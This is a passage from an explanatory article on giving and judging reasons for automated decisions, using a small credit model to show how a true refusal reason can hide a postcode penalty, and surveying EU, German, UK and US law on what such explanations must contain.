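# Explanations that do not reveal the model: giving, testing and judging reasons for automated decisions

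## What an explanation of an automated decision can leave out

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that depends heavily on the system's output. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that such systems now determine who gets a loan, a place on a graduate programme or a job interview. Public bodies also use them to choose which tax returns and benefit claims to examine more closely. The system uses a model, a function that turns facts about a person, such as income or postcode, into a score or a decision. These facts are called features. A learning procedure usually derives the function from records of past cases, such as earlier borrowers and whether they repaid.

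People who lose out from an automated decision want to know why, and in many cases European, British or United States law entitles them to reasons. The provider of the explanation, usually the organisation that uses or sells the model, can give reasons without revealing how the model works. A bank may tell a customer that her income was too low and disclose nothing else. That statement may be true but leave out the fact that most affected the decision, and the customer cannot tell from the statement alone whether it does.

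### The model, its training data and its criteria

A provider that gives a reason may still withhold the model, the training data or the decision criteria. The model is the function that computes a score, including all its numerical weights. The training data are the past cases used to set those weights. The criteria are which features count, whether each raises or lowers the score, and what score is good enough.

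An explanation that discloses a model's criteria, its weights or its training data does not thereby disclose the other two. As de Laat (2017) points out in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, someone with a full copy of a neural network (a model that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums) can see every weight and still be unable to tell how much each input contributed to the result. A list of criteria gives no weights, and neither the criteria nor the weights show what data the model learned them from. Faults in that data pass into new decisions. In de Laat's example of university admissions, prejudiced selectors have labelled some women unfit to study, and a model that learns from those labels may repeat the prejudice. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) likewise separates explanations of how a model used a person's attributes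 from explanations that also cover how the model was produced from its training data. Most refusal letters explain much less than the second kind does.

France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, scores claimants' files for the risk of overpayment, and staff use the scores to help decide which files to check. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) announces the first publication of the model's code, including the variables, their weights and how they combine into a score. Cnaf says it excluded nationality, gender, address and place of residence from the model to limit discrimination. The list of published items does not include the training data, the case files behind the weights.

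Transparency means giving others access to the model, its training data or its decision criteria so they can inspect how decisions are made. It also depends on who gets access. De Laat distinguishes oversight bodies, the individuals affected and the general public, and concludes that for now only oversight bodies should see everything.

### Why providers keep things hidden

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's much-cited *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) describes three obstacles to understanding an automated decision. The first is secrecy, when a company or public body deliberately withholds how its model works. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code or statistics even when they have access to them. The third is complexity, when a model has so many interacting parts that even specialists cannot follow it. A court order can end secrecy, but it does little to help when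 nobody can follow the model. Claimants who cannot read a formula need an expert's help more than a copy of the formula.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque only because it is secret. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes it as a statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess, given access. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method when it ruled on the tool in *State v. Loomis*, because the method was protected as a trade secret. The court still allowed judges to use COMPAS, with written warnings about its limits. Complexity can also make a decision hard to explain. De Laat describes methods that build as many as several hundred decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the applicant, and combine their votes, so no single tree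 contains the reason for the outcome.

A provider may also have more choice about secrecy than it admits. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital-rights association that is suing the French fund, notes in a court filing that the fund put its new code online on 15 January 2026 but five days later was still arguing that the disputed code should stay secret. The association is not a neutral source, but complexity does not seem to explain the secrecy. The fund says that its new model still uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and that it chose this method because people can read it.

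Privacy is a reason to withhold training data in particular, since the records describe real people. De Laat accepts this as a reason to withhold the data from the general public, but he would let oversight bodies access whole databases and individuals inspect their own entries.

The worry about gaming is mostly about disclosing a model's criteria. Once applicants know which features count, some may change a feature without changing what it is supposed to indicate. De Laat explains why this worry hardly applies to a restaurant ranking, since a restaurant that learns that guests reward good food has to cook better. A model that predicts repayment relies on indirect signs, so a borrower who hears that credit cards count against her can cancel them and remain just as likely to default. Gaming takes money or effort, though, and some personal characteristics cannot be changed. A provider that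 cites gaming as a reason not to disclose its criteria should therefore be able to say which features an applicant could actually fake.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag suspect requests for advances of Universal Credit, a state benefit. The department blacked out 17 fields in the model's public record, citing an exemption for the prevention or detection of crime, according to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). The fields cover matters such as how much data there is, how the department collects and stores it, and who it shares it with. Some of this seems unlikely to help a fraudster. Outsiders have little means of testing whether the exemption is justified, because the scheme under which departments publish these records has no complaint route like the one in freedom-of-information law.

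### Reasons produced after the decision

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces afterwards. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that such accounts can be useful to people without revealing how the model works. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they say none of these aims requires the lender to explain the model's internal logic.

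Explanations that highlight only some features have clear advantages for the provider. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, observe that they place no limit on the model's complexity, protect trade secrets, make the model harder to game and seem to automate compliance with the law. But they leave out the other features, and the provider chooses which ones to include. Barocas and colleagues warn that because a counterfactual identifies whatever is easiest to change, it might conceal that the decision depended largely on a characteristic such as race.

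*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) goes further, arguing that anyone who challenges a post-hoc explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, built by a different system with a different logic. This is a fair complaint about explanations that rest on an approximation, but not all of them do. The lender in the income example can enter £45,000 into the model and check whether it approves the application. If it does, the explanation is true of the model, though it covers only one alternative case.

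A true statement about a model can still be a poor guide to it. Researchers use a stricter term, faithfulness, for the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object that many researchers confuse the two. They give the example of a program that learns to write explanations from ones that people wrote. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be when a judge reads such an explanation next to a prediction of reoffending and takes it for the model's reasoning.

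Asking people whether an explanation is good does not show whether it describes how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's verdict on a text by highlighting words. It highlights random meaningful words when the verdict is right and random punctuation when the verdict is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because a sensible-looking explanation would signal a correct verdict. But the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached that verdict. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) therefore treats plausibility as an incentive of the person explaining, which fits a lender that wants its refusals to go unquestioned.

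Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg would ask whether it is faithful enough to be useful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this question has no single answer at present, because established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

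Terminology varies. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses "transparency" to mean the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations. Transparency and faithfulness are better kept apart, because a provider can explain one decision faithfully without giving access to the model, or publish a model that nobody can follow. Fairness is a third, separate property. When El Kacemi and colleagues changed the training of a model that classifies human-rights judgments, its explanations became less faithful on one measure, and disparities between groups did not shrink.

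### A true reason that omits the postcode

A very small credit model is enough to show the gap. A lender records three yes/no features about each applicant, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- I: the applicant has a regular income.
- D: the applicant has a recorded default, meaning an earlier failure to repay a debt.
- Z: the applicant lives in area Z, which the lender identifies by postcode.

The model computes

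Score = 60 − 20·D − 30·(1 − I)·Z

and the lender approves any score of 50 or more. Everyone starts from 60 points. A default costs 20. Living in area Z costs 30, but only for people without a regular income, because the term (1 − I) is zero for everyone else. Eight kinds of applicant are possible.

| Regular income (I) | Default (D) | Area Z (Z) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | approve |
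| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | refuse |

One applicant has no regular income, has a recorded default and lives in area Z. Her score is 60 − 20 − 30 = 10, and the lender refuses her. Its letter gives one reason: "You have a recorded default."

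The reason in the letter is true, and it is sufficient for a refusal, because anyone with a default scores at most 40 whatever the other two features are. But the letter doesn't mention her postcode. She lost 30 points for living in area Z without a regular income, more than the 20 she lost for the default. Even with no default, she would have scored 30 and been refused.

The omission matters beyond her own case. If two people have no regular income and no default, the one who lives outside area Z scores 60 and gets the loan, while the one inside scores 30 and is refused solely because of the postcode. Refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods is called redlining, and de Laat cites it as a case where a coarse feature stands in for race. An applicant who suspected redlining would find no evidence of it in the letter. Five of the eight rows in the table end in refusal, and the lender could truthfully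 explain four of them with the same sentence about a default.

Someone who saw the formula could tell whether the postcode counts, but not why the deduction is 30. Earlier borrowers in area Z who had no regular income may really have repaid less often, or the old records for that area may be sparse or wrong. Finding out which is true would require the training data.

By the definitions above, the letter is partly faithful, since it reports a deduction the model made. It is also highly plausible, because people expect a default to count against them, and this makes the applicant less likely to ask further questions.

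### Questions for whoever gives or judges the reason

Whoever writes this letter, or has to decide whether it is good enough, needs to answer the following:

1. What does European or British law require the lender to tell her, and does that include the postcode?
2. Would United States credit law accept the default as the only stated reason?
3. How can the lender compute reasons from the model's inputs and outputs, and which of its choices along the way determine whether the postcode appears?
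4. If a language model writes the letter, what ties its wording to the credit model's actual output?
5. Which tests would show whether the stated reason is faithful?
6. How much can a single explanation establish about a model that is far more complex than this one?
7. How can a court, a regulator or an outside expert check the reason while the formula stays secret?
8. When would it be better to use, or to publish, a model that people can read for themselves?
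9. Can the applicant do anything with the reason, either to get a different decision or to contest this one?
10. When is an explanation enough, and when must someone open the model?

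## What European and British law require the explanation to say

The lender in the credit example gave one reason for its refusal, a recorded default, and left out the postcode. The duty to explain comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, and it falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If software alone made the decision, the lender must tell the applicant on request which of her data it used, including the postcode, and how it used them. The lender does not have to hand over its formula, and it probably does not have to say why area Z lowers a score by 30 points, because the answer is in other borrowers' records.

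The courts needed years to get this far, and part of the answer dates only from October 2026.

### Two articles and an old dispute

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not list an explanation among these safeguards.

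Article 15(1)(h) comes closer. It entitles people who ask a controller for access to their data to learn whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, the controller must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved and about the significance and likely consequences for them. It normally has a month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same kind of information without being asked, around the time it obtains the data and before it makes any decision.

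Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but no binding article repeats the phrase. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the articles therefore require only a general account of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights. A refused applicant would learn from a general account that the lender considers income, payment history and address, but she would need an explanation of her own case to learn how much her postcode counted against her.

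Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union before it ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, sided with the broader reading. He concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. He argued, much as Selbst and Powles do, that a person cannot contest a decision, or usefully give her view of it, if she doesn't understand how it came about. The Court also recognised a right to an explanation when it decided the case in February 2025.

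### When a credit score is already the decision

People can claim an explanation only once it is clear who made the decision. SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit agency, a private company that holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* (2026). It sells banks, phone companies and landlords a score for how likely someone is to pay. In the critical commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) describes how banks used to refer people with bad scores to SCHUFA, which answered that it supplied only a probability and that the bank decided.

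SCHUFA made the same argument to the Court of Justice, as Mondaq's *Update Data Protection No. 161* recounts. The Court rejected it on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The agency, which knows the formula, can then be required to give the explanation. Otherwise the duty would fall only on a bank that does not know how the score was calculated.

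It is less clear how strongly the third party must rely on the score. The Mondaq update describes banks whose decisions depend solely on it, but the Court's phrase is wider and could also cover a bank whose staff look at each file but rarely depart from the score. In an Austrian dispute, a mail-order company had requested an agency's score to check whether a customer could pay by instalments or on invoice. A negative report could make its system refuse those payment methods automatically. That case is easier to decide than one in which a bank has real discretion.

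The dispute behind the 2023 judgment then went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. It had begun in October 2018, when the plaintiff complained to Hesse's data protection authority and asked that SCHUFA explain its calculation and delete inaccurate records. The authority declined to act in June 2020, and the plaintiff went to court a month later, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The Wiesbaden court found in 2025 that SCHUFA had to explain the score, but an explanation seven years after the complaint is little help to someone who needs a loan.

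### The procedure and principles actually applied

The leading case on content, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. She asked what the assessment was based on. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that the agency had infringed her right of access, but did not specify what the agency had to disclose. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the agency had already told her enough. She challenged that view, and the Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" requires.

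*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment, states that the controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm alone is not enough, since most people would find it neither concise nor intelligible.

The letter about the default fails this test because it names only one of three items of data and does not mention how the lender used the other two. The lender cannot defend the letter by arguing that a default alone would have led to a refusal, because the Court asked about the data the controller used, and the lender used the postcode.

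It is harder to say how much detail the lender must give about each item. Richard de la Tour would require the lender to describe its method, its criteria and their weighting. He also quotes guidelines by Europe's data protection authorities under which general information is enough, such as the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level". For the small credit model, an aggregate weight would be misleading. The postcode counts only against people without a regular income, so "address has a medium weight" would not be accurate for any applicant. But Richard de la Tour also wants the person to understand the reasons for her own result. When features interact in this way, the lender can only achieve that by explaining the interaction.

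The Court also suggested that a controller could tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does. The explanation for the refused applicant depends on whether "result" means the decision or the score. If it means the decision, no single change would have altered it. She would have scored 30 without the default, and 40 with either a regular income or an address outside area Z, and the lender would still have refused her in each case. If it means the score, the same figures show that her postcode lowered it more than the default did. The judgment gives a credit profile as its example of a result, which favours reading "result" as the score. A lender can avoid the problem by reporting both the score and the decision.

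Richard de la Tour excluded algorithms from what a controller must disclose because people without technical expertise could not understand them. That reason applies to a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, but hardly to the small credit model, which fits in a table of eight rows. He added that a controller may disclose its algorithm voluntarily as long as it also explains it. A lender with a simple model could therefore meet its duty by sending the table with the applicant's own row marked.

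### How the applicant can check that the explanation is accurate

The agency's explanation to the Austrian customer was easy enough to read, but it did not match the agency's assessment of her. The information she received suggested a particularly high credit rating, while the profile the agency had generated treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court therefore asked whether the right of access also lets a person check that the controller used the logic it stated.

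The court had appointed an expert, who took a strict view. As Richard de la Tour reports, the expert thought that the customer needed all of the following:

- the personal data that went into each factor, and whether the agency had weighted them;
- the formula, with an intelligible explanation of every value in it;
- the functions that turned each piece of information into a value, including any ranges, such as age bands;
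- a list of at least 25 comparable profiles from the same period, calculated under the same rule and not anonymised.

The other profiles allowed a comparison. If the agency had described its rule correctly, the rule should reproduce their scores as well as hers. The weakness of this test is that somebody has to choose the cases. In the small credit model, 25 applicants with recorded defaults would all be refused, which would seem to confirm the explanation in the letter. Two applicants with neither a default nor a regular income, one inside area Z and one outside, would be enough to reveal the postcode rule. A controller that picks its own comparison cases can easily leave out such a pair.

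Richard de la Tour excluded the algorithm and, as a rule, other people's personal data from the list, though he thought anonymised examples could help. But he kept the list's aim. The information must be complete enough for the person to verify that it is accurate and that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and criteria and the result.

A person can do part of this check with arithmetic if she has the numbers. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that everyone starts with 60 points, that a default deducts 20, and that her score was 10. She can work out that the default leaves her with 40, so something else must have deducted 30. The original letter gives no numbers, so she has nothing to compare. Anyone judging an explanation under the GDPR should therefore ask for the score and the points before trying a more elaborate test.

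The Court's own answer omits the phrase about a causal link. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central paragraph, under which the person may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to obtain a specific result. Those words come closest in this case law to requiring faithfulness. They plainly exclude an explanation like the one the Austrian customer received. They also create a risk for controllers that explain a complex model through a simpler approximation, since the approximation is not the procedure they applied. How close an approximation must be to count as accurate remains open.

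### Trade secrets go to an authority or a court

Credit agencies have usually answered requests for more detail by pointing to trade secrets, and courts used to accept this. In 2014 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled against a woman who had needed three attempts to finance a car. The credit agency SCHUFA had first confused her with someone of a similar name. It then found that it had almost no information about her, so it scored her by comparing her with a group of other people. Zeit Online's *Bundesgerichtshof* (2014) reports that SCHUFA told her the scores but not how it had reached them, and that the court allowed it to keep the formula secret. She could not find out which of her characteristics had put her in that group.

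Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must hand that information to the supervisory authority or the court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. The Court held that the GDPR rules out provisions like Austria's, which excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret.

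Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts between explanation and secrecy. If the controller does not have to disclose the algorithm, it can usually describe the method, the criteria and their weighting without revealing the secret. This seems right for a complex model but is less obvious for a small one, where the criteria and weights are practically the whole formula. Once the lender in the example had explained its deductions properly, it would have little left to protect, and it might well ask for the matter to go to court.

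The Vienna court pointed out that if only a judge sees the details, the person who asked for the explanation may be unable to check it herself or contest the decision effectively. Richard de la Tour answered that the court can also order full or partial disclosure once it has seen the material. The Munich lawyer Thomas Helbing reads the judgment as resolving the conflict in favour of data protection in principle, without creating a general duty to disclose the algorithm. The controller can no longer decide alone what is secret, but the applicant depends on a court or authority having the time and skill to test a model, which the judgment cannot guarantee.

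### Germany's Federal Court of Justice in October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice applied these rules to SCHUFA in four cases (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). The claimants had asked in 2023 how SCHUFA calculated their scores. A year before the ruling, the Higher Regional Court of Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including how it weighted its criteria. In that court's view, people must be able to check a score for plausibility and errors but need not be able to recalculate it, according to ZDFheute's *Schufa-Score* (2026).

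The Federal Court set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back. The Dresden court had not established whether any score had played a decisive part in a company's decision about the claimants. Without such a decision, the special right to an explanation does not arise, even if a person is unhappy with their score. People can still ask what data SCHUFA holds on them, as *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) points out.

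In principle the claimants have to prove that the score was decisive, which is difficult because the bank holds the evidence. In June 2025 OLG Nürnberg (2025), a higher regional court, left the whole burden of proof with the consumer, reasoning that the agency could not see into its customers' decisions any better than she could. That is a fair point about the agency, but the ruling left consumers with a right they could hardly ever use.

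The Federal Court made the proof much easier. *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (dpa-AFX, 2026) explains that the consumer has to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the written reasons that the judges named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers. SCHUFA can still rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the bank refused for some other reason, so Hubrig goes slightly too far in describing it as a reversal of the burden of proof. Keeping the refusal letter and asking SCHUFA which scores it sent, to whom and when, would help anyone who may want an explanation later.

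SCHUFA sorts its information into data types, such as past payment defaults, credit activity in the last year, length of credit history and, in some cases, address data. Rijo reports that the written reasons also require SCHUFA, if a score was decisive, to explain how it rated each data type and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. For the small credit model, such an explanation would reveal the use of the postcode and its weight relative to the default.

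The letters that SCHUFA sent in 2023 would not have met this standard. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) describes tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, with a reference to further information online. According to Rijo, the letters also included a risk rating for each type of data. The reader could see that she had received a poor rating in a category, but not how much that category had affected her score.

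The court also doubted whether the right extends to the "base score", a general figure that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. A company cannot draw strongly on a score it does not receive. The court found two parts of the claimants' requests too vague, so the claimants now have to reword them. A request that names a particular score, the company that received it and the decision that followed is more likely to succeed than a general demand to see how the system works.

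Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that SCHUFA welcomed the outcome as confirming its practice on central points. SCHUFA won all four appeals, but hardly because of the quality of its explanations. Martin Baumann of the data protection organisation noyb told Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa* that requiring people to show a significant disadvantage first would erode the right of access. Hubrig likewise objects that people may now look into the calculation only after missing out on the loan or flat.

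The objection has force, because an error in a person's data is easiest to correct before it harms her, and a hidden postcode rule affects a whole neighbourhood, not just those who apply and then go to court. But the narrower reading has a basis in the text, because Article 15(1)(h) refers to the decisions covered by Article 22, and those must affect someone significantly. Article 15(1)(h) requires the information "at least" in such cases, so legislators can extend the requirement to others, as Germany has done for credit scores.

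### New rules for credit and for AI systems

A new German rule on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. ZDFheute reports that credit agencies must now disclose on request every score they calculated for a person in the past twelve months, the data they used and the criteria that influenced the score most. According to Reuters, people have this right even if they have not been refused a loan or tenancy. The rule addresses much of Hubrig's criticism for German credit scores, but it does not help people assessed by other automated systems or scored in countries without a similar rule.

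Naming the most influential criteria may still not satisfy the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. A February 2024 draft of the rule, summarised in slides by Blasek (2025), also covered how the categories of criteria, and the criteria within them, are weighted relative to each other. That draft lapsed before it became law. Under either version, a person who has been refused can still rely on the GDPR for an account of the procedure actually applied to her. SCHUFA has introduced a points-based score with twelve criteria, which it plans to use exclusively by the end of 2028.

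The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since the same date. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can request human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This right covers a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also put her view to the lender and ask it to review the assessment and the decision. The word "involves" makes this wider than Article 22 of the GDPR, since a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee sign off on the result. The duty falls on the lender even if it bought the score from an agency, in which case it will need enough information from the agency to give a proper answer.

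Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most that assess creditworthiness, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law gives no such right. It is most useful where a human made the final decision and Article 22 of the GDPR therefore does not apply. The main elements need not include every factor, so a lender might argue that a default is a main element but a postcode is not. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has since amended the Act, so anyone who wants to rely on the article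 should first check the amended timetable.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed substantial amendments to them. PPC Land reported at the time that the amendments still needed legislative approval.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may now make significant decisions automatically on most lawful grounds, although strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. It must have safeguards that give people information about the decisions it makes about them and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

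These safeguards apply to decisions with no "meaningful human involvement". An employee's involvement is unlikely to count as meaningful if they only click a button to confirm the software's output. It is less clear whether it counts if they read the file and then usually agree with the score.

The right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved also survives in British law, but what it requires is less certain than in the EU. British courts may take account of judgments that the Court of Justice has given since the end of 2020, including C-634/21 and C-203/22, but they need not follow them. A refused applicant in Britain can still argue that she cannot contest a decision without knowing the main reason for it, though she cannot cite the words "actually applied" as binding authority.

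The 2025 Act gives the courts a procedure for handling secrecy that is similar to the European one. When a person and an organisation disagree about what the right of access covers, the court can inspect the disputed information, but it cannot order the organisation to show that information to the person until it has decided that she is entitled to see it.

The table compares the main rules as they would apply to an automated refusal of credit.

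| Rule | Trigger | Content | Who owes it to whom | Secrecy | Is faithfulness demanded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A request, where a decision is solely automated and has a significant effect; a score counts if a third party draws strongly on it | Which data the controller used and how; the procedure and principles applied | Controller to the person concerned | Disputed material goes to an authority or court, which weighs the interests | Yes, through the words "actually applied" |
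| German scoring rule, from 20 November 2026 | A request; no refusal necessary | Scores from the past twelve months, the data used and the most influential criteria | Credit agency to the person scored | Too new for settled case law | Not expressly |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A request, where the credit assessment involves automated processing | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | Lender to the consumer | No rule of its own in Article 18(8) | Not expressly |
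| AI Act, Article 86 | A request after a significant, adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Organisation using the system to the person affected | Exceptions possible under EU or national law | Not expressly |
| UK GDPR after the 2025 Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; on request, meaningful information about the logic | Controller to the person concerned | A court can inspect disputed information before ruling on access | Not expressly; the EU judgments are not binding |

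## What United States law requires the explanation to say

A letter that gives the default as the only reason would probably not satisfy United States credit law. A lender has to name every principal reason for a refusal, and the default was not the largest deduction from the applicant's score. The lender could fix this by adding "income" and "place of residence" to the letter. It would not have to tell her how many points she lost, or that the postcode counts against only those people who have no regular income.

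No federal law gives people a general right to an explanation like the one in the GDPR. Credit decisions have their own rule. For jobs, housing and other services, the duty to explain depends largely on the state, and new rules in three states start to apply in 2027. The Constitution's guarantee of due process adds some protection, but only against public bodies.

### The principal reasons for refusing credit

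The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Congress added a duty to give reasons in 1976, long before lenders used machine learning. Regulation B sets out the details in 12 CFR 1002.9, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes an official commentary on it.

The lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give her the specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Regulation B does not let the lender give as a reason that she failed to reach the passing score or fell short of its internal standards.

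The CFPB's commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The small credit model has only three features, so the lender would struggle to justify leaving out the postcode for lack of room.

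The lender must also give the actual reason when that reason looks odd. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car, which a lender must disclose even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear. This puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, so a lender that refuses someone because of an old car cannot substitute "insufficient income" as a more sensible-sounding reason.

The rule requires much less detail than the European one. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who reads "place of residence" can tell that the lender considered where she lives, and she can ask a lawyer or regulator to look into it, but she will not know whether the lender objects to her area, her street or her distance from its nearest branch.

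If a lender scores applications first and has staff review those that pass, the commentary also requires it to take the reasons from the stage the applicant failed. If her score falls in a grey band and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. Separately, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that bought a credit score from an agency to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if one is the number of recent enquiries). Those factors explain the agency's score and do not replace the lender's own reasons for refusing the loan.

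The lender calculated a score from all three features, so the commentary's rules on scoring fit the case better than its rule on automatic denial. Under the scoring rules, it is hard to justify leaving the larger deduction out of the letter. The lender's best defence is the rule on automatic denial, which requires a lender that refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, for example, to disclose that specific factor. A default also always leads to refusal in the small credit model, but through the score rather than a separate rule.

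### Picking reasons by comparison with averages

Regulation B lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. Its commentary describes two acceptable methods and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. Both methods compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average a comparison group achieved for that factor. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. In one method the comparison group is all applicants, and in the other it is only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

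This works well for a points table, in which each factor has its own points. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a table in which everyone starts with 60 points and loses 20 for a default, 20 for living in area Z and 10 for having no regular income. The pass mark is still 50, and the refused applicant again scores 10. If 10% of all applicants have a default, 25% live in area Z and 20% have no regular income, applicants lose an average of 2 points for defaults, 5 for area and 2 for income.

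| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, applicants who score exactly 50 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | −20 | −2 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| Area Z | −20 | −5 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| No regular income | −10 | −2 | 8 | −10 | 0 |

Only applicants with no regular income, no default and an address outside area Z score exactly 50. They lost the same 10 points for income as she did, so her shortfall on income is zero when she is compared with them. Compared with all applicants, she has a shortfall of 8 on income, and the lender might include it as a third reason. The default and the area have the largest shortfalls under both baselines, and neither baseline would justify a letter that mentions only the default.

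The choice of baseline can matter more in other cases. If nearly all of a lender's applicants lived in area Z, the average applicant would also lose almost 20 points for area, so an applicant from Z would score only slightly below average on that factor. Comparing each applicant with all applicants would then move the postcode down the list of reasons because the lender applied the deduction to so many people.

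### When income and area share one deduction

The original formula, 60 − 20·D − 30·(1 − I)·Z, has a single 30-point deduction for income and area together. The commentary's methods start from the applicant's score on each factor, but this formula gives no separate score for income or area.

The lender could try to create those scores by dividing up the 30 points. No applicant can score between 50 and 59, so the nearest group above the pass mark is everyone with 60, and they lost no points at all. Her shortfall for each factor is therefore whatever the lender assigns to it:

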